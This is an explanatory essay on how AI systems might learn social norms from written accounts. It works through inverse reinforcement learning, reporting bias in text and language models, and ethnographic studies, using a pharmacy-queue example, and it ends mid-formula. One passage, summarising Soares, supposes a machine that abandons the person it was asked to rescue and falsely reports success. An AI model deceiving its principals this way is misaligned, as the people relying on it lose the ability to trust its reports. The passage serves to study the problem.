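# Learning human norms from written accounts of behaviour

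## Norms, observed behaviour and written accounts

People in every community hold each other to standards of conduct, most of which they have never written down as rules. An AI system that works among people still has to respect these standards, which includes knowing when to wait, what to keep private and whose permission to ask. Much of the early technical research proposed teaching machines such things by having them watch what people do and infer their goals. Another source is the vast amount of text in which people describe one another's conduct, including complaints, diaries, court judgments, novels and online posts. Learning norms from written accounts means inferring what a group permits, expects and forbids from descriptions of behaviour rather than from direct observation.

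In a hypothetical pharmacy, a camera above the counter films the queue for an hour, and software turns the footage into a log of who stood where at each second. Of the forty customers who come in, thirty-eight go to the end of the line. The other two, a woman and a man, walk straight to the counter. The pharmacist serves the woman at once, while the man turns round after a few seconds and goes to the back. That evening a customer describes the hour to a friend: "A man marched past all of us and demanded his prescription. He could at least have asked first, with a sick child waiting right there, and the pharmacist was quite right to send him to the back."

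The log contains a trajectory for each customer, which is a step-by-step record of the situations an agent was in and the actions it took. The message is an account, which is a written description of someone's conduct by a person who saw it, heard of it or invented it. The message leaves out almost everything that happened in the hour, but a visitor from a country without queues might learn more about queueing from it than from the log.

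### Norms and values

A norm is a shared standard of what people in a group may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) defines a norm more strictly, as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a particular context. Enough members of the community must follow the instruction, and enough must demand that others follow it too. This demand distinguishes a norm from a popular taste. Many people take milk in their coffee without insisting that other customers do the same, but they do expect other customers to line up.

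A value is something a person or group cares about, and it can count for or against many different acts. Fairness, for example, applies to wages and the marking of exams as well as to the pharmacy queue. It does not by itself settle whether someone with a ten-second question may go straight to the counter. A pharmacy could be fair by having people line up, by giving out numbered tickets or by serving the sickest first. The norm is whichever arrangement the people there have come to expect of each other.

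The conditions about following and demanding match an older distinction in social psychology. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of. The two mostly coincide, since people tend to do what their neighbours demand, but they can differ. Suppose that the pharmacy has a strip of tape two metres from the counter and a sign that asks customers to wait behind it so that they do not overhear. On a busy morning most customers stand well past the tape, yet they say, if asked, that people should stay behind it, and they resent strangers standing close while they discuss their own ailments. A machine that copied the majority would stand past the tape too. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* mentions real cases of this kind, in which people still strongly demand a practice that has begun to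 decline. Under its strict definition, a rule that hardly anyone keeps is no longer a norm, even if people strongly insist on it. The looser usage, in which the demand alone makes an injunctive norm, fits written evidence better, because so much of what people write about conduct consists of demands.

Norms also vary in strength and from one setting to another. The paper rates strength on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), and English has words for the steps between, such as "frowned upon", which is weaker than "forbidden". In preliminary surveys for the paper, participants stated the norms for everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the prescriptions they gave were specific to the scene. Agreement on the eight leading norms ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. A machine that learns "the norms of a society" must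 therefore learn a very long list of small rules, many of which a good part of the population would not name.

Scholars differ on how much punishment has to do with norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically visible in regularities of behaviour that social sanctions and pressure maintain. The 2019 paper leaves sanctions out of its definition because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it. A learner that identifies norms by looking for punishment will therefore find the least evidence for the norms people follow most consistently.

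### Inferring goals from behaviour

The standard technique for learning from observation is inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or act, and a system learns by trial and error to collect a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies the behaviour, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain it.

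The method describes the world in terms of states and actions. A state, written s, is everything relevant about the situation at one moment: who stands where in the line, who is at the counter. An action, a, is something the person can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. R is the reward function that the algorithm is trying to find. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward, measured by R, that a person can expect on average from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Since nobody acts perfectly, researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often without always choosing the best:

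P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q_R(s, b))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person in state s takes action a, if R is what the person cares about. The exponential function, exp, turns every score into a positive number and a fixed difference in score into a fixed ratio of probabilities. The denominator sums over every action b open to the person, so the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

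In an invented version of the pharmacy example, each minute of waiting lowers the reward by one unit, the line takes ten minutes, and walking directly to the counter takes one. If R counts only waiting time, Q is −10 for joining the line and −1 for going to the counter, so with β at 0.5 a customer has about a 1% chance of joining the line. If R also includes a penalty of 15 for walking past people who are waiting, Q for the counter falls to −16, and the chance of joining the line rises to about 95%. A customer's joining the line is thus about 87 times likelier under the reward function with the penalty. An algorithm that starts with a prior probability for each candidate R can multiply in one such likelihood for every choice it observes. After forty customers, the version without the penalty has almost no probability left, despite the two exceptions.

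The method detects that something keeps people from the front of the line, but the penalty of 15 it infers might reflect a conviction that pushing in is wrong, fear of a scene, or shyness. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* raises the same problem with the example of a summer beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Behaviour does contain some clues. People wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways, and waiting is inconvenient, which suggests that appetite alone doesn't explain what they do. But the paper argues that inverse reinforcement learning without further enrichment cannot distinguish acts that benefit the individual from acts that benefit the community, or norms for everyone from norms for some. An algorithm that observed a classroom would infer that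 the teacher keeps breaking the rules, and one that observed the pharmacy would infer the same about the pharmacist, who walks past the line all day.

Prohibitions are even harder to learn from observation, because people usually comply with them without doing anything a camera could film. The log does not record that forty customers refrained from reading each other's prescriptions. More footage would not solve the general problem either, because a formal result shows that behaviour cannot determine the reward function without an added assumption about how people choose.

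### What an account leaves out and what it adds

The customer's message looks hopeless as data for the formula. The sum in the denominator needs the full set of options, and the message mentions only one thing the man did and one thing he might have done. There may have been a second counter for collections, and it may have been closed. The algorithm multiplies over many observed choices, while the message describes a single incident and doesn't indicate whether people push in daily or once a year. People also tend to write about what strikes them as unusual, so counting stories would not recover the rate. The formula also assumes that the actor knows what state he is in, but the man may have thought that the line was for vaccinations. The footage at least shows which way he was looking and whether the sign was in his view, while the friend who reads the message has no evidence of what he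 saw or believed.

The message adds information that the log has no place for. "Quite right" is a verdict. The sick child is a reason, and mentioning it suggests that need counts for something in this queue. The log records that a man turned round and went to the back, which he might have done because he had forgotten his glasses. According to the message, the pharmacist sent him there, so his walk was a sanction. The most valuable addition is the remark that he could have asked first, which describes something that didn't happen and so couldn't have been filmed.

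That act never took place, so footage of this hour could not show it. Mentioning it implies that someone who asks may perhaps go ahead. This might also explain why the log shows two people being treated differently for doing the same thing, since the woman may have asked.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* distinguishes four kinds of evidence for norms: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Instruction is the most direct, but signs are rare and spoken instructions perhaps rarer. Disapproval, such as a rebuke to someone who pushes into a line, clearly shows that a prohibition exists and that someone has broken it. But nobody praises a customer for standing in line, and a learner can see a rebuke only after a violation, which may be rare in a well-behaved community. Writing eases this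 scarcity because thousands of people who were not there can read about a single rebuke. However, they learn about the verdict, the reason and the sanction from one narrator, whose annoyance may have coloured the account.

The paper concluded that observation alone would not produce agents competent in norms, and recommended that designers supply a starting set of norms by hand for the agent to update. The argument about observation still holds because it depends on what behaviour contains, but the recommendation is somewhat dated. Developers now start from language models (neural networks trained to predict text), which learn from a great many written accounts of behaviour before anyone writes a rule for them.

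### The proposal in alignment research

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Around 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which discusses whether researchers should formulate ethics directly or have machines learn it from human "behaviors, brains, writings". The survey expresses doubt that anyone could write the rules out. Even a literal rendering of a body of law was far out of reach, and it would have worked badly because legislators assume that someone will interpret the law case by case. The survey lists three drawbacks of learning: people may be unable to inspect what the system has learned, the system may easily misconstrue context, and it may overfit, matching its examples so closely that it fails on new ones. It also suggests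 that learning makes an objective result easier to reach within a limited domain.

The survey does not compare written accounts with observed behaviour, but the drawbacks it lists do not apply equally to both. Misreading context is a greater danger with written accounts, because their writers have already left out most of the context. Norms learned from accounts may be easier to inspect, since a system that learns a norm from sentences has at least some chance of stating it in one. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) later listed "value sourcing" and inverse reinforcement learning under separate headings, which allowed for sources other than observed behaviour.

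Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considered a system that learns what to value from labelled examples, and worried about what the examples leave out. In a well-known machine learning parable, a program learns to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods, but fails on new pictures. One set of photographs was taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to recognise brightness. A training set of happy people and suffering people could fail in the same way if it did not include a mechanical doll that imitates happiness, labelled as worthless. Written accounts have many such gaps, since people who tell the pharmacy story, for example, will not mention that customers should not take medicine out of each other's bags.

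Soares also saw a limit in inverse reinforcement learning as it then stood. In one example, a person asks a machine to bring a friend into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report success and use the resources it saved to make the person's life more pleasant. If the person's preferences concern only what they observe, the machine satisfies them better by lying. The same problem applies to written accounts, since they are also reports. A system rewarded for conduct that reads well would have a reason to improve the account and neglect the conduct.

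A machine can understand a norm without being disposed to follow it, as Soares stressed. A narrower question is whether understanding would be enough if someone told the machine to do what is right. *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, states the proposition that if a machine competent in natural language is told to "do the right thing", its grasp of the word will pick out what people would recognise as right. The page also raises the doubt that competence with simpler categories may not carry over to "right", because the word's boundaries depend on human values, which are complicated.

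Rohin Shah's sequence of posts *Value Learning* examines "ambitious" value learning, which tries to avoid catastrophe by giving an AI system the correct utility function (a complete numerical ranking of outcomes). Shah argues that it may be enough for a system to infer and follow human norms instead. People do not know their own values well, but they routinely learn their society's norms, as children do when they learn not to litter or take other people's things. Unlike values, norms mostly concern what not to do, and they leave many choices open. A customer who has joined a line may read, hum or stare at the ceiling, and the norms do not make any one of these the best action. Norms also belong to groups, so a newcomer can fit in by learning which side of the road people drive on without working out why they want to be safe.

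Shah gives examples of norms that can be inferred from the state of a room. A clean carpet suggests that people should not cross it in muddy shoes, and an unbroken vase suggests that they should not knock it over. People who hire a cleaner don't mention the vase in the contract, because they rely on norms that both sides already know. In Shah's plan, humans stay in charge of the long-term direction and use AI systems as tools, so the systems need much less than a full theory of human values. However, most AI methods maximise a quantity, and there is no obvious way to express norm following as one. A system that pursues a goal within a fixed list of prohibitions may also find a way around them, and this risk grows if the world changes and the list does not. Still, written accounts are well suited to learning norms, because people write complaints about what somebody should not have done far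 more readily than they describe what they want from life.

In *Learning Normativity*, an agenda from 2020, Abram Demski argues that norms come out of a complex negotiation between people, so a learner should not assume that they maximise any set of values. He also argues that common behaviour contains a lot of information about norms, but that a learner cannot get them by imitation alone. His model is the way people learn a language. Everyone makes slips, and a child learns to treat them as mistakes, not as another way to talk. Speakers recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and they cannot state all the rules of their own grammar, though the rules they can state are of some help. A language seems to have no single correct usage, only the usages of different groups of speakers, and the same seems true of queueing. This affects whose standard the learner acquires, but each group's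 standard still differs from its members' slips.

Demski contrasted this with the GPT models of the time, which learned to imitate human text, including its errors. Developers have since added training on human feedback, but Demski did not regard feedback as a gold standard either. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations go wrong, and the wording of a judgement can mislead. For example, people who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes mean that it is bad. *Learning Normativity* therefore asks for a learner that treats each piece of feedback as limited evidence, keeps several interpretations open, and can decide later that the teacher was mistaken. A reader of the pharmacy message needs to be able to do the same, because the narrator may simply have been in a bad mood.

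The most recent of these works, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), criticizes the reward function itself. It argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values, and that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values have no common measure. A thick word, such as "rude", both describes and judges. In the worked example above, the number 15 represented all the customers' objections to the man, but the customer who wrote to her friend could have called him rude, inconsiderate or desperate, and each word would have implied a different rule.

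## Which acts get written down

The customer who wrote to her friend about the pharmacy described one man out of forty people. As almost anyone would, she left out the thirty-eight who went to the end of the line, because there was nothing to tell about them. The reporting rate is the probability that somebody writes down an act of a given kind once it has happened. This rate differs by large factors between kinds of act, so even a large collection of accounts is not a fair sample of conduct. This affects both what a learner can conclude about common behaviour and which norms it will come across at all.

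### The arithmetic of reporting

Suppose that every customer either queues or pushes in. Over some period n_Q customers queue and n_P push in, and the reporting rates for the two acts are r_Q and r_P. On average, people will write n_Q × r_Q accounts of queueing and n_P × r_P accounts of pushing in. The odds of pushing in among the accounts are therefore:

(n_P × r_P) / (n_Q × r_Q) = (n_P / n_Q) × (r_P / r_Q)

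The odds of an act in text equal its odds in conduct multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rates. The overall amount people write cancels out.

Suppose 980 of 1,000 customers queue and 20 push in, and people report 1% of the queueing and 50% of the pushing in. That gives 9.8 accounts of queueing and 10 of pushing in, so pushing in makes up 2% of the conduct but about 50% of the accounts. The formula gives the same result, since odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by 50 are almost even. A reader who treated the accounts as a representative sample would get the descriptive norm wrong, concluding that half the customers push in. The reader might still get the injunctive norm right, because most of the accounts of pushing in are probably complaints.

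Someone who knows the reporting rates can correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Then 9.8 accounts at 1% stand for 980 customers, and 10 accounts at 50% stand for 20. Survey statisticians do the same with groups that they have sampled at different rates. The corrected figure is somewhat sensitive to chance, since each account of queueing now stands for a hundred people. If customers happened to write seven accounts of queueing instead of the expected 9.8, the estimated share of pushing in would rise from 2% to 2.8%. The correction also assumes that the incidents people report resemble the ones they don't. If people report only the queue-jumpers who shove, the learner will estimate the number of queue-jumpers correctly but wrongly conclude that the typical one shoves.

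Usually nobody knows the rates, and then the accounts are compatible with almost any frequency. The same even split in the text could come from any of these towns:

| How many times likelier people are to report pushing in than queueing | Share of customers who push in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Collecting more text does not help to choose between the rows. A million accounts would give a very precise estimate of the odds in the text but would not help estimate the ratio of reporting rates. Somebody has to count the acts another way, at least for a while, and an hour of footage from the camera above the pharmacy counter would supply that count.

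### Why a strong norm can leave few reports

A learner might give up on frequencies and count complaints instead, on the theory that people complain more about breaches of stronger norms. The number of reported violations per visit is the violation rate times the reporting rate for violations. As a norm gets stronger, fewer people break it, and those who see a breach are more likely to report it. The product can go either way. The figures below are invented, with a small rule, a middling one and a very strong one from the same pharmacy:

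| Norm | Visits with a violation | Violations that someone reports | Reports per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have your prescription ready at the counter | 20% | 1% | 2 |
| Do not push in | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Do not take medicine from another customer's bag | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1 |

Pushing in happens a tenth as often as fumbling for a prescription but is fifty times as likely to be reported, so it produces five times as many reports. Theft of medicine happens 1/200 as often as pushing in, but the reporting rate can only double, because it cannot exceed 100%. Theft therefore produces a hundredth as many reports as pushing in. Because violations can fall towards zero while the reporting rate is capped, any norm that people keep faithfully enough will have few reports. A learner that ranked the three norms by number of complaints would put theft of medicine last, below fumbling for a prescription.

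The table counts each event once and gives rates per visit, so it does not prove that strong norms are missing from all text. Over a billion visits, even the theft of medicine would produce 100,000 reports, and people may retell one shocking case thousands of times. People write a lot about murder, although the prohibition against it is about as strong as any. The norms most likely to be missing from text are those that hardly anyone is tempted to break, such as the rule against lying down to sleep on the pharmacy counter, and those of small communities that few people have written about.

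### Evidence from counts of words

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named the discrepancy between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". They wrote for researchers who extracted general knowledge from large text collections and tended to assume that frequent statements describe frequent things. Their main source was a set of phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. The text mentioned people winning races six times as often as losing them, although most races have more losers than winners.

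The comparison closest to a social norm concerns punctuality. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Gordon and Van Durme also examined the output of KNEXT, a program that turned sentences into general claims about what a person may do. It derived the claim about being late 31,168 times and the claim about being on time 14 times. The processing had raised the ratio to about 2,200 to 1, partly because the program filtered out some kinds of sentence.

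Nobody has counted how often most acts happen. Road and air crashes are an exception, because the US government records them whether or not anyone writes about them. In 2006 it counted 4,341,688 car crashes, 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, where a plane crash was any event that damaged the aircraft. Gordon and Van Durme found 1,748,832 mentions of car crashes or accidents in the web text, 269,158 for motorcycles and 603,933 for planes. That is about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. These figures are not true reporting rates, since the web pages also covered other years and countries, and many of them mentioned the same famous disasters. Still, a plane crash received roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, so the factor of fifty in the pharmacy example seems cautious.

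Linguistics partly explains why people report some things and omit others. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener can take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme added that people write about what interests them. They hypothesized that people will mention an unsurprising fact if they care enough about it, as when reports of a forest fire list the homes it destroyed, and will omit an unusual fact if it is trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. A breach of a petty rule may therefore go unreported even if it is rare. Different genres also over-report different things, as sports pages and financial newspapers do, so a correction factor worked out for online complaints would be wrong for novels or court records.

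A sentence about an exception often reveals what its writer considered normal, which is lost when accounts are simply tallied. Gordon and Van Durme gave the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, applied the idea to how often people do ordinary things. Someone who writes that she hadn't slept in days implies that people normally sleep at least daily. Similarly, "he got served without even queueing" reports a violation and presupposes that customers queue. Ten such complaints are better evidence that most customers queue than their number would suggest. The method depends on writers having met exceptions, which are very rare for the most faithfully kept norms.

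### Whether language models inherit the bias

A language model is trained to predict text, so it can learn perfectly how often texts mention murder and still estimate poorly how often murder occurs. But unlike a program that counts phrases, it can combine indirect evidence from many sentences. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated the earlier comparisons with models from 2018 and 2019. They used published US statistics to estimate how often a person does or undergoes various things in a lifetime, from breathing to being murdered, and compared these frequencies with the models' scores for each verb. They measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they differ more. The divergence from the estimated frequencies was 2.94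 for raw phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models greatly overestimated rare events; BERT's most probable completion of "The person is" was "killed". They did better than the counts on some everyday acts, including eating and blinking, but the overestimates made their overall results worse.

Each model's errors reflected the text it was trained on. BERT, trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, overestimated dying. RoBERTa, trained on text from the web, overestimated newsworthy events such as arrest and murder. Shwartz and Choi also tried the remedy of treating exceptions as clues to what normally happens. They asked models to choose between two outcomes of an event and added sentences of the form "but surprisingly she did not lose her appetite" to the evidence. This usually made the choices worse. The largest GPT-2 model's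 accuracy fell from 61% to 60%, and that of a small version of another model, XLNet, fell from 55% to 49%. The models associated onions with watering eyes but gave too little weight to the word "not".

These results are now dated, and later tests were more encouraging about the effect of model size. Colour is a convenient test because people agree on what colour a banana is but seldom mention it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed the pattern in large text collections, where writers attach a colour word less often to objects with one typical colour than to objects that come in several. Small models exaggerated this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models trained on language alone can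 overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from words occurring near each other.

It is unclear how far this applies to conduct. Many texts presuppose a banana's typical colour, so a large enough model can infer it. But the share of customers who push into a queue varies from town to town, and few texts presuppose a figure. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) discusses the harder problem of telling likely events from unlikely ones. It suggests that models may predict unlikely events as readily as likely ones because texts contain too many unlikely events. Pushing in is such an event, since it is possible but mostly doesn't happen. Present-day systems are several generations beyond GPT-3 and are very unlikely to rate murder as more common than breathing. But none of these experiments measured whether a model can accurately estimate how often people keep a norm, and a correct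 answer about breathing is weak evidence that it can.

Images may help supply what text leaves out. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites findings that models trained on both images and text overcame more of the bias about visual properties than text-only models did. Gordon and Van Durme had already suggested sampling video to recognise mundane acts that nobody describes.

### Ethnography as a test case

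Anthropologists had the same difficulty long before language models existed. An ethnography is a description of a community, usually by an outsider who has lived there, and for many societies a few ethnographies are most of what people elsewhere can read about their norms. The Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies with each paragraph indexed by subject, let researchers compare societies without visiting them. These researchers learn norms entirely from written accounts, and they have to decide what to do when an ethnographer does not mention a norm.

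Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used the archive to test a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, from helping relatives to respecting other people's property. They took 60 societies from a sample designed to represent the regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed for more than a year. The researchers collected every paragraph that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and added others by keyword search. This produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

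Two of the authors read all the paragraphs and noted whether any of the seven behaviours appeared as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three then settled their disagreements. In the end, 761 paragraphs contained a moral judgement of at least one of the behaviours, yielding 962 observations.

| Behaviour | Paragraphs approving | Societies, out of 60 |
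|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing a disputed resource fairly | 17 | 9 (15%) |

Of the 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they considered open theft admirable because it showed dominance, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

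A society whose ethnographers never mentioned bravery counts in this study as one where the researchers did not observe it. Such a society lowers the percentage for bravery but cannot contradict the theory, because Curry and colleagues tested the theory only on societies with data. They say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and that their percentages are probably too low. They also found more of the seven values in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs, with a correlation of 0.43, and they attribute much of the variation between societies to differences in coverage. The number of paragraphs alone explains a little under a fifth of that variation (0.43 squared is about 0.18), though it is a crude measure of how closely an ethnographer attended to morals.

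Uneven reporting makes the near-unanimous approval more convincing in one respect. Most ethnographers would have been astonished to find a people who despised courage or thought it wrong to help a brother, and would usually have reported it. Finding only one contrary observation in 603 sources is therefore good evidence against widespread disapproval. It is much weaker evidence against indifference, which is dull to write about. The readers did not formally code for indifference, though Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed it and saw no cases. The coding rules were also generous, since the phrase "property rights" alone counted as approval of respecting property.

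The low figure for fairness, 15%, could have several causes. Ethnographers may seldom have written about fair division. The definition was also narrow, covering only divisions that settled or prevented a conflict. The third reader had initially marked 148 paragraphs as fairness that the other two had not, mostly cases of general sharing. People in these societies may also have had fewer dealings with strangers of equal status, and so needed rules of fair division less often, as the theory itself would suggest. The published percentage is consistent with all of these explanations, just as the even split of pharmacy accounts is consistent with every row of the table above.

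The search missed some norms because it covered only seven kinds of cooperation. In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about the treatment of the dead and about sexual conduct, and that punching a stranger in the face would cause trouble in any community. The search left out these norms even where ethnographers described them at length.

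Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the analysis to 256 societies and replaced the human readers with software that counts words from a dictionary of terms for each of the seven values. The study again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtain their food. These results agreed with the earlier hand-coding, which is good evidence that counting words can substitute for slow human reading. The agreement does not show that the archive is complete, because both methods depend on the same kind of source. A word count is also zero whether a community has no such norm or its ethnographer took no interest in the matter.

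Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, studied norm violations instead of approval. They chose one ethnographic document for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies and searched it for five kinds of violation and four kinds of punishment. Adultery appeared in 59% of the documents, religious violations in 31%, violations of food rules in 25%, rape in 17% and cowardice in war in 6.9% (nine documents). Physical punishment appeared in 38%, material penalties such as fines in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%.

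The researchers had planned to record whether the evidence showed that each punishment occurred, showed that it did not occur, or did not discuss it. In all 131 documents they found one case of evidence against a punishment, from a Turkish-speaking community where an ethnographer recorded that adultery brought no material penalty. For the analysis they gave each variable a 1 if any paragraph supplied supporting evidence and a 0 if none did. A 0 can therefore mean that a society lacked the punishment or that its ethnographer didn't mention it, so the percentages are safest to treat as lower limits. They support Garfield and colleagues' conclusion that such punishments are far from rare in small societies without central leaders, but not a claim that two-thirds of societies never execute anyone.

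Longer documents were more likely to contain evidence of every kind of punishment, and Garfield and colleagues adjusted their statistical model for page count. This adjustment doesn't correct for what ethnographers paid attention to. The researchers note that gossip tends to take place where outsiders can't hear it, so the figure for damage to reputation is probably too low. They also found this punishment more often in egalitarian societies than in stratified ones, contrary to their prediction. People in egalitarian societies may rely on it more, but the same pattern would appear if ethnographers who found no courts or chiefs to describe wrote more about gossip.

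The figure for cowardice is lower than the one for bravery in the study of cooperation, which found approval of bravery in 53% of its societies. The two studies used different samples, and a single document is less likely to mention any given act than a whole archive is. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if warriors rarely ran away, or if most ethnographers never saw a battle. A reader who looked only for violations would have missed a norm that people expressed as praise, which suggests that a learner should collect praise and stated ideals as well as complaints.

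Ethnographers also seem to record rules more readily than rates of compliance. In a 1976 survey cited by Garfield and colleagues, Broude and Greene coded attitudes to extramarital sex for 116 societies. People condemned it for both sexes in 53 of these societies, and condemned it for women but allowed it for men in another 50. The survey had data on how common it was among men for only 55 societies, and it was common in 38 of those. The written record was thus about twice as complete for the injunctive norm as for the descriptive one, and anyone who inferred behaviour from the rule would often have been wrong.

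Some anthropologists avoid part of the problem by starting from a list of violations instead of a general description. Such a list can include offences that nobody punished. Garfield and colleagues mention a study of 444 verified transgressions among the Mentawai, farmers in Indonesia. The study found no evidence that uninvolved third parties punished offenders, although they often mediated. It was mostly victims who demanded a penalty. An analysis of 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea found that third parties often played an important part. The two peoples may well differ, but the court cases also include only disputes that somebody brought to court.

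## Reading an account: the act, the judgement and whose norm it is

A learner has to turn a written account of an act into evidence about a norm. Suppose a customer at the pharmacy writes, "Ana went to the front of the queue. A man behind her muttered something, and the clerk served her." Most readers would conclude that Ana pushed in and that she shouldn't have. The text states neither, so readers infer both from what they already know about queues. A machine without that knowledge would need another way to infer a rule from these three acts.

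### Taking a short account apart

Listing who did what is fairly easy. Ana went forward, the man muttered and the clerk served her. The circumstances are harder to establish because the writer gave almost none. Ana may have queued earlier and left to fetch a form, or the clerk may have called her name, which would make going forward a different kind of act from pushing in.

The learner also has to look for signs that somebody judged the act. A verdict is the plainest sign, and a sanction, such as sending someone to the back, is nearly as plain. An apology is good evidence because the person apologising admits that the rule exists and applied to them. An excuse such as "sorry, my son is ill" is even more informative, because the speaker accepts the rule and also claims that it has an exception. Tone can also convey a judgement, as when a narrator writes "marched" instead of "walked", but it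 is easy to misread. The account of Ana contains no verdict, apology or excuse, and "went" is a neutral verb. The only possible sign of judgement is the man's muttering, which may have been about the price of his tablets.

Emotions can also reveal a judgement. Schaumberg and Skowronek varied the emotion a person expressed about an act and measured what observers inferred about the norms of that person's group (*Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, 2022). Across five studies, observers who learned that someone was ashamed of an act concluded that it was inappropriate in that person's social setting, and they adjusted their own behaviour to fit. If Ana had blushed, that would have been better evidence than the muttering, because people rarely gain much by condemning themselves.

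Even a clear judgement belongs to somebody in particular. Each reading below fits the account of Ana, and each leads to a different norm:

| What may have happened | Norm it would support | Whose norm |
|---|---|---|
| The man was complaining about Ana | Do not go ahead of people who are waiting | The man's, and perhaps other customers' |
| The clerk saw nothing wrong | Customers with a quick errand may go ahead | The clerk's or the pharmacy's |
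| The clerk disapproved but served her anyway | Staff should not argue with customers | The clerk's |
| The man was angry but kept his voice down | Do not make a scene in a shop | The man's |
| The clerk had called Ana's name | Go to the counter when staff call you | Ana's and the clerk's |

Several of these could be true at once. The narrator may hold yet another standard, since she thought the incident worth writing down but did not say what was wrong with it. If Ana is a character in a novel, the author's and readers' norms matter too. An author who has a bystander mutter without explaining why relies on readers to know the rule already, so the scene is evidence about the readers' norms even though the incident never happened. More accounts might help to choose between the rows, but inferring a rule from several accounts is a separate problem.

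### A program that learns from what people tell it

Much of this difficulty disappears if people state the norm outright. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that learns from such statements. It stores each norm as a frame, a record with four slots: a behaviour, the context in which it occurs, an evaluation and a prevalence. The evaluation can be obligatory, optional or impermissible. The prevalence can be "continuously", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". A frame needs a behaviour and at least an evaluation or a prevalence.

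The separate slots distinguish what is normal from what is normative. "People rarely eat on the bus" fills the prevalence slot, and "You should not eat on the bus" fills the evaluation slot of the same frame. The frame counts as a descriptive norm if people do the behaviour often or continuously, and as an injunctive norm if the behaviour is obligatory or impermissible. Olson and Forbus chose this over a stricter definition that they quote from Sarathy's dissertation *Sense-Making Machines* (2020). Under that definition, people must both follow a norm and insist on it. Their example is cheating, which they describe as common although hardly anyone would call it permissible.

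To fill a frame, the program first parses the sentence into logical statements. Hand-written rules then search these for a word of obligation or frequency, a human action and a place. The program labels an action obligatory if the sentence uses "should", "must" or a bare command such as "Sit in church". It labels the action optional if the sentence uses "can" or "may", on the Gricean assumption that a speaker who meant "must" would have used the stronger word.

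People often contradict each other, so the program combines their statements with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that allows some belief to stay uncommitted. Each statement puts a mass of 0.9 on the evaluation it expresses. The other 0.1 goes to the whole set of possible evaluations, as an allowance for the speaker being unreliable. Two bodies of evidence, m₁ and m₂, combine as follows:

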